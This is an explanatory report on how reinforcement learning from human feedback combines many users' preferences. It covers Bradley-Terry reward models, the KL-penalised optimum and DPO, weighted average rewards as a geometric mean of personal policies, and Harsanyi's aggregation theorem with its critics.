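# Averaging reward functions across users in reinforcement learning from human feedback

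## How comparisons from many people become one reward function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it to turn a language model, which initially predicts how a text continues, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The judgements come from many people, who differ in how long they like answers to be and how blunt they want advice to be, but the result is usually one model for all of them.

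One proposal for handling the disagreement gives each user a reward function, a rule that assigns every possible response a number, higher for responses the user likes more. Developers would then train the model to maximise the weighted average of these functions. Ordinary RLHF also combines many people's judgements, but whether it maximises such an average depends on how the standard procedure combines them.

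### From a comparison to a trained model

The method was originally designed for a single judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs tasks whose reward functions are hard to write down, such as a backflip. They showed a person two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict the answers by scoring each clip, and the program learned to behave in ways that earned high scores. About an hour of feedback was enough for the backflip. Contractors supplied the human answers in these experiments, but the formal set-up has one "human overseer" with one set of preferences.

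Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, with a team of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The model then generated several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor said which were better. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, using another 31,000 prompts and no further human labels.

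The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred the new models at about the same rate. This is evidence of wide agreement that the new models beat GPT-3, but even people with conflicting tastes could easily agree on that. Ouyang and colleagues asked for more work on inputs where people disagree. They claimed only to have trained the models toward the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

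### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting a reward model requires some link between rewards, which nobody observes, and choices, which anybody can record. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. According to it, a person picks response y over response z with probability

P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the person picks each response half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, the person picks the response with the higher reward with probability 0.73. This probability rises to 0.88 for a difference of 2 and 0.95 for a difference of 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats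 the other.

Developers fit the reward function by maximum likelihood, meaning they look for the one that makes people's actual choices as probable as possible. If people choose y in 73 of 100 comparisons between the same two responses, the best-fitting reward for y is higher than the other response's by log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1.

People sometimes make mistakes even on easy comparisons, but the model implies that mistakes vanish as the gap between two responses grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

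The predicted probability that someone chooses one response over another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If someone's rewards for two responses to a prompt are 2 and 1, adding 100 to both leaves the difference at 1 and the predicted probability at 0.73, so no number of comparisons could tell the two cases apart. In symbols, (r(y) + c) − (r(z) + c) = r(y) − r(z). The constant c can differ from prompt to prompt and, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, from person to person. Choices alone therefore never determine the level of anybody's rewards.

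Doubling every reward, however, does change the prediction: the difference of 1 becomes 2, and the predicted probability that a person chooses the higher-reward response rises from 0.73 to 0.88. Within the model, the size of a reward difference therefore measures how reliably a person chooses one response over the other, which can be tested. People disagree about whether it also measures how much the person cares.

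### The penalised objective and its solution

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. They do not simply chase the highest reward. The reward model learned from responses of a certain kind, and its scores become unreliable for text that looks very different. Unchecked training could also collapse the model's variety into a few high-scoring answers. So the objective includes a penalty for departing from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training:

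maximise [average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π] − λ · KL(π, π_ref).

Here x is the prompt and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The weight λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from π_ref.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in full:

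π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x).

The best policy takes the reference probability of each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why the formula is right, solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ · log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λ · log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective gives λ · log Z(x) − λ · KL(π, π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when π is π_opt and positive otherwise, so π_opt is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

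Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With λ = 1, the optimal policy gives the better response 73% of the time. This matches the Bradley-Terry figure because λ = 1 and the two responses start out equally likely, but the two figures generally differ. With λ = 10, the optimal policy gives the better response only 52% of the time, and with λ = 0.1, the odds in favor of the better response are about 22,000 to one. If the reference policy gave the better response only 1% of the time, the trained policy would still give it less than 3% of the time at λ = 1.

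Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because Z(x) absorbs the constant. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy. So although comparisons cannot determine the constant, finding the optimal policy does not require it.

The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution, and a real network trained by reinforcement learning only approximates the result. The formula is still the standard benchmark, and it holds for any reward function. If r is a weighted average of many users' rewards, the formula gives the best policy for that average.

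### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same formula in the other direction. The expression for r above says that any policy can stand in for a reward function: up to a constant, the reward of a response is λ times the log of how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference policy does. Put that expression into the Bradley-Terry model. The term λ · log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels, which is fortunate because computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. What remains is the probability of each recorded choice written in terms of the policy alone:

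P(y over z) = σ(λ · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − λ · log(π(z|x) / π_ref(z|x))).

With DPO, developers can adjust the policy directly to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. This requires no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as the gains. DPO keeps the same assumptions about people, because it still fits a Bradley-Terry model with a single reward function, which is now stored inside the policy.

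### User types, weights and pooled data

So far, this report has used a single reward function r, as if one person had made every comparison. To represent disagreement, Shirali and colleagues sort people into user types. People of the same type u share one reward function, r_u. Each person could in principle be their own type, but nobody collects enough comparisons to learn millions of separate functions. Each type has a user weight w_u, which is its share in the average. The weights are non-negative and sum to one.

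Within a type, the Bradley-Terry model holds as before: a person of type u picks y over z with probability σ(r_u(y) − r_u(z)). Now draw a person at random from the whole population, with each type appearing in proportion to its weight. The chance that this person picks y is the pooled preference probability:

P(y over z) = sum over types u of w_u · σ(r_u(y) − r_u(z)).

When comparisons from many people are pooled without a record of who made which, the data can reveal only these probabilities, however large the dataset. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing identity a "hidden context" because it influences the choices but is not given to the reward model as an input. The term also covers more than disagreement between people. The same problem arises when raters judge some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness,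 and the dataset doesn't record which instruction they were following.

The literature uses the letter beta for at least two unrelated things. Rafailov and colleagues and Shirali and colleagues use it for the strength of the KL penalty, which is λ here. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use it for a property of people, which is called choice sharpness and written b here. They give each person a utility v(y) between 0 and 1 for every response y, and the person picks y over z with probability σ(b · (v(y) − v(z))). A person offered the best conceivable response and the worst picks the better one only 73% of the time if b = 1, but more than 99% of the time if b = 5. In this notation, a type's reward is b times its utility.

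The word "temperature" is also used inconsistently. Gölz and colleagues use it for b, so a higher temperature means more reliable choices. Shirali and colleagues use it for a number that divides the reward difference, so a higher temperature means noisier choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues use lambda for a technical penalty on large learned utilities, which is unrelated to the reference policy.

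### One reward function for everybody

Standard RLHF and DPO fit a single reward function to the pooled data, assuming that it describes everybody. Shirali and colleagues call this the preference homogeneity assumption. Gölz and colleagues describe the result as the utility of a "mythical user", an imaginary person whose tastes best explain choices made by many people. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't require a single function for all users. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate function to each user's own comparisons, but that requires a record of who chose what.

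The mythical user generally cannot even reproduce the pooled choices. Under a single Bradley-Terry model, the odds of picking one response over another equal e raised to the difference in their rewards. Because these differences add, the odds multiply, so the odds of picking the first of three responses over the third equal the odds of picking the first over the second times the odds of picking the second over the third. A mixture of Bradley-Terry models need not obey this rule.

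Suppose users compare a warm, a neutral and a curt reply to the same message. Half of them like warmth and have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for the three replies. The other half don't care about tone and choose at random. In the pooled data, the warm reply beats the neutral one with probability 0.69, the average of 0.88 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. The neutral reply beats the curt one equally often. A single Bradley-Terry model that fits both comparisons, each with odds of 2.23 to 1, would multiply the odds and predict that warm beats curt with odds of 4.97 to 1, a probability of 0.83. The true probability is 0.74, and it could not exceed 0.75 however strongly the first group disliked curt replies, because the second group picks the curt reply half the time.

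The misfit can be small. Shirali and colleagues prove that it exists using two equally common types whose rewards for three responses are 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4. The multiplication rule predicts a probability of 0.919 that the third response is preferred to the first, while the mixture gives 0.917, a difference too small to notice in practice. With only two responses there is no misfit, because some reward difference matches any single probability. The misfit grows as types differ more in what they want or how strongly they want it.

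Maximum likelihood gives an answer even when the model does not fit the data. In the example of the three replies, if all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best single reward function places neighbouring replies about 0.63 apart. It then predicts a probability of 0.65 for neighbouring replies, when the true value is 0.69, and 0.78 for warm against curt, when the true value is 0.74. These errors come from the form of the model, so more comparisons of the same kind would not remove them. The average of the two groups' rewards places neighbouring replies 1 apart. The pooled reward and the average agree on the order of the replies here. They can disagree in other cases because the pooled reward ranks responses by Borda score, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. A response's Borda score is the average probability that it beats an alternative drawn from the data.

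## What it means to maximise the average reward

Take a prompt x and a response y. Each user type u has a reward r_u(x, y) for that response, and the average reward is the weighted sum

r̄(x, y) = sum over types u of w_u · r_u(x, y).

If 70% of users have a reward of 2 for a response and the other 30% have a reward of −1, its average reward is 1.1. Shirali and colleagues call this the user-weighted average reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, use the economists' name for it, utilitarian welfare. The training objective simply puts r̄ where the single reward function used to be:

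maximise [average of r̄(x, y) over the responses y that π produces] − λ · KL(π, π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward for a randomly drawn user and a randomly drawn response. The policy depends only on the prompt, so users of every type get the same distribution of responses to a given prompt.

The unknown constant in each type's rewards still doesn't change how responses rank, because averaging adds the same number to every response. But doubling r_u changes the sum exactly as doubling w_u would, so the objective makes sense only if reward differences are comparable between people.

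### The best policy is a geometric mean

The average reward is a reward function like any other, so the formula for the penalised optimum applies to it directly:

π_avg(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̄(x, y) / λ) / Z(x).

Call this the average policy. Its relation to what each type would have chosen alone is less obvious. Let π_u be the personal policy of type u, the one that would be best if everybody belonged to that type. It equals π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_u(x, y) / λ) / Z_u(x). Raise each personal policy to the power of its user weight and multiply the results together:

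product over types u of π_u(y|x)^(w_u) = π_ref(y|x)^(sum of the w_u) · exp(r̄(x, y) / λ) / C(x).

C(x) combines the Z_u(x) terms and is the same for every response. The weights sum to one, so the exponent on π_ref is 1, and the right-hand side is the average policy up to a constant. The average policy is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the personal policies, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) derives the general case, in which the weights need not sum to one and the reference policy gets the remaining weight. If the weights summed to 0.8, its exponent in the product would be 0.2.

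Taking logarithms turns the geometric mean into an ordinary average of log-probabilities. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. They trained one model per objective and averaged the models' scores for each next token during generation, so anyone could change the weights without retraining. Their objectives included helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, but the algebra is the same for user types. With three equally weighted objectives, the method achieved 12.8% more reward than merging the models' parameters, although it did worse than full retraining when balancing harmlessness against humour. The identity holds for whole responses, so averaging token by token is only an approximation.

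A second derivation shows what kind of compromise this is. For type u alone, the penalised objective equals λ · log Z_u(x) − λ · KL(π, π_u). Averaging over types gives a constant minus λ times the weighted sum of KL(π, π_u), so the average policy is the one with the smallest average divergence from the personal policies. KL divergence is not symmetric, however. Reverse the order inside it, and the policy that minimises the weighted sum of KL(π_u, π) is the mixture, the ordinary weighted average of the personal policies' probabilities. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) states both results as exact identities. (Readers who look them up should check the definitions. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, call KL(π_u, π) the forward divergence, while *Probabilistic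 Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses that name for KL(π, π_u).)

KL(π, π_u) is large when π often produces a response that type u's personal policy would almost never produce, so minimising it makes responses that some type dislikes less likely. KL(π_u, π) is large when π rarely produces a response that the personal policy produces often, so minimising it keeps every type's favourite responses from becoming rare. Razafindralambo and colleagues liken the geometric mean to a logical AND and the mixture to a logical OR.

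The AND is soft because each type's weight limits its influence. Suppose a type with 5% of the weight gives a response a reward 10 lower than the alternative's. People of that type would pick the alternative more than 99.99% of the time. At λ = 1, this difference multiplies the odds of the response by e^(−0.5), a cut of only 39%. At λ = 0.1, it cuts the odds by more than 99%.

Sorting people into finer types does not by itself change the average policy. If researchers split one type into two identical types and divide its weight between them, the two new exponents sum to the original exponent.

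### A worked example

Suppose people ask a model for feedback on a draft. Half of them want blunt criticism and half want encouragement. The model can give a blunt reply, an encouraging reply or a balanced one. The rewards for these replies are 4, 0 and 3 for people who want criticism, and 0, 4 and 3 for people who want encouragement. The average rewards are 2, 2 and 3.

Let λ = 1 and let the reference policy produce each reply a third of the time. The average policy then gives the replies probabilities of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, in proportion to e², e² and e³. The personal policy of the people who want bluntness gives 0.72, 0.01 and 0.27, and the other type's personal policy gives 0.01, 0.72 and 0.27. An equal mixture of the two personal policies gives 0.37, 0.37 and 0.27.

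| Policy | User gets own favourite | User gets balanced reply | User gets other type's favourite | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| Average policy | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2.58 |
| Equal mixture | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 2.27 |
| Each user's own personal policy | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 3.68 |

The mixture does worse than no training, even though each of its two policies is the best possible policy for one type of user. Half the time a user gets a reply from the policy made for their type, worth 3.68 on average, and half the time one from the policy made for the other type, worth 0.85. The average policy departs further from the reference policy than the mixture does, but it still scores higher after the penalty, 2.45 compared with 2.25.

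A person who asks the average policy for feedback gets the balanced reply more than half the time and the reply they dislike about one time in five. The mixture gives people the reply they want most more often than the average policy does, but it is just as likely to give them the one they dislike. Somebody who asked the mixture twice might think they had reached two different models.

A smaller λ widens the gap. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that as λ shrinks, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest weighted reward, which leaves anybody whose own best response is different worse off. At λ = 0.1, the average policy gives the balanced reply almost every time, so each user gets a reward of 3 and nobody gets 4. The mixture gives each of the two extreme replies about half the time, for an average reward of 2.

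Averaging does not always favour a compromise. If the balanced reply had a reward of 1 instead of 3 for both types, the average rewards would be 2, 2 and 1, and the average policy would produce the balanced reply only 16% of the time.

### What the average reward is not

The response with the highest average reward may not have the highest win rate, which is the share of comparisons a response wins. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a population in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats, and argues that a model trained on averaged preferences will favour directness. Whether directness has the higher average reward depends on how strong the preferences are. If the 60% favour direct answers by 2 and the 40% favour caveats by 4, direct answers win 54% of comparisons, but caveats have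 the higher average reward, by 0.4. Some methods aim to maximise the win rate instead. For example, Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues describe in their survey, looks for the policy with the highest win rate against its toughest opponent.

The pooled reward, which standard training fits to everybody's comparisons, differs from the average reward. In the feedback example, it ranks the replies correctly but scores the balanced one only 0.45 above the others, compared with 1 under the average reward. A policy trained on the pooled reward at λ = 1 would produce the balanced reply 44% of the time instead of 58%, and its expected average reward would be 2.44 instead of 2.58. Unlike the average reward, the pooled reward also depends on which responses the dataset compares.

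A mixture of policies gives each group its turn, which a developer may well want, but the average policy does not. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward functions so that the share of them preferring one response to another matches the share of people who do, then train a policy on each. One use they propose is to pick a policy at random for each request, in proportion to its weight, which keeps the outputs varied over many requests. They recommend this for creative work such as writing stories. The average-reward objective scores one response at a time and gives no credit for variety, so any variety in the average policy comes from the KL penalty and from ties.

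The average is over people, but a dataset consists of comparisons. If 10% of raters make half of the comparisons, averaging over comparisons gives them half of the weight. Developers also average over prompts, since one model has to answer all of them. Shirali and colleagues note that this changes nothing in theory, because a policy that can take any form can be optimal for every prompt separately. But a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so common prompts and the people who send them influence it more than rare prompts and their senders do.

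### Whose average, for which prompt

Shirali and colleagues, like the survey by Halpern and colleagues, define the average over the same population for every prompt. But people do not all send the same prompts. Suppose clinicians are 2% of a model's users and ask about a certain drug interaction 50 times as often as anybody else. They then ask about half of the questions the model gets about it. A cautious explanation for lay readers probably has the highest average reward across all users, but the reply with the highest average among the people who ask might include doses.

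The weights must therefore depend on the prompt, written w_u(x), and somebody has to decide what they represent. Weighting by who sends the prompt makes sense when the answer affects only the sender. It makes less sense for a request to write a persuasive message to a third person, who is affected but isn't a sender. Ouyang and colleagues faced a version of this problem with OpenAI's early instruction-following models. Their prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, most of whom had come off a waiting list, so training implicitly followed what those customers found valuable. The paid labellers who judged the responses could not see where a response would be used. A customer might also want an app that keeps people on the platform as long as possible, which its end users may not want.

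The formula for the average policy takes the weights as given, so it works with any of these choices and produces a different policy for each set.

### One policy or many

In the feedback example, giving each user their own policy earned 3.68, far more than any single policy could. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a starker case, with two equally common types of user and two responses. The first type gets utility 1 from the first response and 0 from the second, and the second type gets the reverse. A fixed policy that produces the first response with probability p gives the first type an expected utility of p and the second type 1 − p, so the average is 1/2 whatever p is. A policy that can depend on the user's type can always produce the response that user prefers, and earns 1.

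Both responses have an average reward of 1/2 here, so moving away from the reference policy would add a penalty without raising the average reward. The average policy is therefore the reference policy, and training on the average reward would leave the model unchanged even though everybody in the population has a clear preference.

The advantage of personalising depends entirely on how much the developer knows about the user. Brodkey and colleagues point out that personalisation gains nothing if the context is unrelated to people's utilities, because averaging a context-dependent policy over all contexts gives a fixed policy with the same average utility. If the context identified the user's type correctly 75% of the time, a policy that relied on it would average 0.75 in their example.

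When the developer has some information about the user, the policy with the highest expected reward, after the penalty, is again an average policy, but each type of user is weighted by the probability that this user belongs to it. This policy is the ordinary average policy when the developer has no information and the personal policy when the information is complete. In the feedback example, the balanced reply has the highest expected reward until the probability that the user wants bluntness passes 75%, so below that level even a personalised model should mostly give the balanced reply.

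Some evidence suggests that even coarse information about users is useful. Brodkey and colleagues trained policies on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. They compared a policy that depended on which groups a person belonged to with a single policy from Nash learning. For the worst-served group, the best fixed policy for that group would have earned 8% more on average than the group-dependent policy, and 28% more than the single policy. These results may not carry over to open-ended conversation, but *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which gathered conversations with language models from a diverse sample of people, is consistent with them. It concludes that we should not expect one model to satisfy everyone in a population.

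Personalisation is most attractive when tastes differ strongly, the model can tell them apart and the consequences fall on the user alone. One argument against it is that developers often cannot observe a user's type when the model is answering, which is the first reason Shirali and colleagues give for wanting a single policy. This reason is weaker now that many products have accounts, custom instructions and memory. But knowing who someone is isn't enough to know what they want. Halpern and colleagues note that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that the same person's preferences change with the context.

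The small number of comparisons from each person also limits personalisation. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) address this by proposing either to learn features that everybody shares and fit only a few parameters per person, or to sort people into clusters. Clustering still averages across the people in each cluster, so the average reward remains relevant even to developers who personalise.

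Other objections to personalisation would stand even if the model knew everything about its user. Halpern and colleagues deliberately keep their set of reward functions small, partly because extreme personalisation could reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy may be preferable where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. This is a good reason not to tell each user what they would like to hear about vaccines, but a weaker reason for averaging, because the average policy also depends on what people like. If enough users reward a comforting falsehood strongly enough, the average policy will produce it for everybody. The argument supports standards that hold regardless of anybody's rewards, and a developer could impose those on a personalised model as well.

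## Arguments for averaging rather than another rule

A developer who knew every type's reward function would still have to choose how to combine them, and averaging is one option. A max-min rule scores a response by the reward of whichever type likes it least. The Nash product, from John Nash's theory of bargaining, multiplies the types' rewards together, so one very low reward sharply lowers a response's score even if the others are high. All three rules pick the balanced reply in the feedback example, but they often pick different responses in other cases.

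Two arguments favour weighted sums. The first, from 1955, starts from the requirements for a society to choose rationally. The second, from 2025, starts from what can be learned about rewards from comparisons.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The older argument comes from the economist John Harsanyi and concerns lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a coin toss between two prizes. A policy is a lottery over responses, so the theorem looks well suited to language models. It has three premises:

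1. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the expected-utility axioms.
2. Society's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
3. If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent between them (Pareto indifference).

Under the main axioms, the ranking must be complete and consistent. If Q ranks between P and R, some mixture of P and R must be exactly as good as Q. If someone is indifferent between Q and Q′, they must also be indifferent between a lottery that yields P or Q and one that yields P or Q′ with the same probabilities. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, regarded this last axiom, usually called independence, as the decisive one. Anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks lotteries as if assigning each outcome a utility and preferring the lottery with the higher expected utility.

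Harsanyi used "society's ranking" to mean the ranking of some individual who judges what is good for society. For a language model, that individual would be the developer.

The conclusion, in the form that Coulhon and Mongin (1989) give it, is that social utility equals a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant:

u = (sum over people i of a_i · u_i) + b.

To see why, describe each lottery by the list of everybody's expected utilities. If two lotteries have the same list, everybody is indifferent between them, so by premise 3 society is too. Social utility therefore depends only on the list. Now mix two lotteries half and half. Each person's expected utility for the mixture lies halfway between their expected utilities for the two lotteries, and by premise 2 the same is true of society's. Other mixtures work the same way. So social utility is a function that turns any mixture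 of lists into the same mixture of values, and the only functions that do this are weighted sums plus a constant. (Coulhon and Mongin point out that Harsanyi's original proof was faulty, but they supply another.)

A max-min developer, who ranks responses by the lowest utility anyone gets, violates either premise 3 or independence, depending on how they score lotteries. Suppose one response gives two people utilities of 1 and 0, a second gives them 0 and 1, and a third gives them 0.5 each. Both people are indifferent between the third response and a coin toss between the other two. If the developer scores each response by its lowest utility and then averages, the toss scores 0 and the third response scores 0.5, which violates premise 3. If the developer instead calculates each person's expected utility and then takes the lowest, the toss and the third response both score 0.5. But the first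 two responses each score 0, so the developer is indifferent between them but prefers the coin toss to either one, which violates independence.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine the weights or even guarantee that they are positive. A society that maximised Alice's utility minus Bob's would satisfy all three premises, since the difference stays the same whenever both are indifferent. Harsanyi acknowledged in a note that ruling this out requires a further postulate. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves uses a stronger Pareto condition, under which society must prefer a lottery that is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. This rules out both maximising Alice's utility minus Bob's and ignoring Bob altogether.

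The axioms also leave the scale of each person's utility open, determining it only up to a choice of zero and unit. As with rewards, changing the unit has the same effect as changing the weight, so Greaves can write the conclusion as an unweighted sum by choosing units that absorb the weights. This is why Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, calls the result an axiomatisation of "weighted utilitarian" rules, and Greaves agrees that it establishes no more than that. In Nebel's summary, the philosopher John Broome takes the open weights as a clue to how we compare people. He thinks that when we judge that a benefit to Alice counts for more than some benefit to Bob, we are already comparing the two benefits. On this view, a developer cannot first measure everyone on a common scale and then choose the weights, because the two steps are one decision.

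The theorem also applies to only one fixed set of preferences at a time. The economist Amartya Sen objected that it allows the weights to change when preferences change, and Mongin (1994) proved a version that covers many sets of preferences at once. Developers who retrain a model as its users change their minds would need a version like Mongin's.

### Do the theorem's utilities measure welfare?

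Sen and Weymark also object that the utilities in the theorem represent how people rank lotteries and may not measure how well their lives go. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare, so that they prefer a sure welfare of 4 to a coin toss between 0 and 9. In a society where one person has welfare 9 and another has 0, total welfare is 9 and total utility is 3. If both have welfare 4 instead, total welfare falls to 8 but total utility rises to 4. The theorem is compatible with choosing the equal society, which a utilitarian about welfare would call a mistake. Sen concluded that the theorem is "primarily a representation theorem". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) quote this remark before defending the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism.

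Harsanyi replied that anybody who accepts the premises will maximise a weighted sum of these utilities anyway, and that refusing to call them welfare would be a "camouflage operation". Greaves defends him differently, arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to any one numerical scale. Harsanyi therefore had no independent quantity to confuse with utility, she argues, and the dispute is largely about words. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) granted that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected-utility theory that Broome and Mathias Risse pointed out, but he did not think Broome and Risse's proposal settled the normative question.

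Harsanyi's reply is a good one for a developer choosing a training objective, because the theorem specifies which numbers to add up, whatever we call them. But those numbers must describe choices between lotteries, and RLHF does not collect such numbers.

### Rewards for responses are not utilities for lotteries

People who label data for RLHF compare single responses, and the Bradley-Terry reward measures how reliably they choose one over another. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) justifies averaging by Harsanyi's theorem, but concedes in a footnote that its utilities apply to fixed outcomes, not lotteries. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also appeals to the theorem, and notes that it requires a set of prospects that contains all mixtures of its members. The set of policies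 meets that requirement, but the paper's model of individual choice is again Bradley-Terry applied to pairs of single options.

This gap can change which reply has the highest average. In the feedback example, people who want bluntness have rewards of 4, 0 and 3 for the blunt, encouraging and balanced replies. If these were also their utilities for lotteries, they would be indifferent between a certain balanced reply and a gamble with a 75% chance of a blunt reply and a 25% chance of an encouraging one. But they may find the balanced reply mushy, and prefer the gamble whenever the chance of a blunt reply is above 25%. Then their utilities are 4, 0 and 1. If the people who want encouragement feel the same way in reverse, the average utilities of the three replies are 2, 2 and 1, and the balanced reply goes from best to worst. Yet everybody could make exactly the same choices between single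 replies in both cases, because the noise in a person's choices need not depend on their attitude to gambles.

The appeal to Harsanyi therefore requires the further assumption that people value a policy by its expected reward. Developers could test this by offering people a choice between one reply and a coin toss between two others. This is an unusual question to ask about a chatbot, but people could answer it. Some would probably violate the axioms, as Harsanyi expected. He suggested falling back on the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and reasoned perfectly, but preference datasets don't contain those.

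### Fairness, beliefs and the separateness of persons

Even with the right utilities, someone who dislikes weighted sums can reject a premise of the argument for them. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) doubted that society's preferences should satisfy independence. Suppose two people want something that only one can have, and society is indifferent about who gets it. Independence then requires society to be indifferent between giving it to one of them and tossing a coin for it. Many people think the toss is fairer. The same problem arises in Brodkey and colleagues' example of two opposed types and two responses, where every fixed policy has the same average utility.

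Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, answers Diamond by describing outcomes in more detail. If winning something in a fair draw and being given it by decree are different outcomes, people who care about fair procedures can give them different utilities, and the weighted sum will reflect that. This preserves the theorem, but the RLHF reward r_u(x, y) can't represent the distinction, because it depends only on the prompt and the response, not on how likely the other response was. Harsanyi conceded less to Diamond. In a 1975 paper, he argued that welfare economists have no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality", a phrase from the paper's title.

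The penalised training objective also violates independence. If the reference policy produces the two responses equally often, the objective ranks them equally but ranks an even split above either one alone. This preference comes from the reference policy rather than from fairness, since with a reference policy that split 90 to 10, the best policy would also split 90 to 10. Harsanyi's theorem can therefore support the average-reward term but not the objective as a whole.

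The Pareto premise can be a problem when people agree only because their beliefs conflict. For example, two people might each be 90% sure of winning a bet in which the winner gains 1 unit of utility and the loser loses 1.2. Each expects to gain 0.78, so both want to bet, but the bet lowers total utility by 0.2 whoever wins. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's theorems hold under risk, where the probabilities are given, but do not extend to uncertainty, where people must supply their own. How often a policy produces each response is a matter of risk, but whether a response's advice about a diet or an investment will work is uncertain, and people's rewards for the response partly express their beliefs about that.

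John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, objected to the conclusion. A person can sensibly put up with dental treatment to have healthy teeth, because the person who suffers also benefits. Rawls argued that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons when they extend this reasoning to society, where the losers and the winners are different people. If a change to a model gives 90% of users a gain of 1 and the other 10% a loss of 8, the average rises by 0.1, even though the 10% get nothing in return for their loss.

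Harsanyi can say that his theorem requires only a coherent ranking that respects unanimity, and never treats society as one big person. A follower of Rawls might answer that the mistake is to demand a person's kind of coherence from a society, and Diamond's coin toss gives that answer some support. In a second argument, Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anybody, with that person's tastes, and reasoned that such an observer would maximise the mean of everybody's utilities. Rawls used a similar thought experiment to argue for making the worst-off people as well off as possible. Greaves calls the decision theory behind Rawls's choice "highly non-standard". A person who always maximised the worst possible outcome would turn down any prize, however large, to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of ending up slightly worse off.

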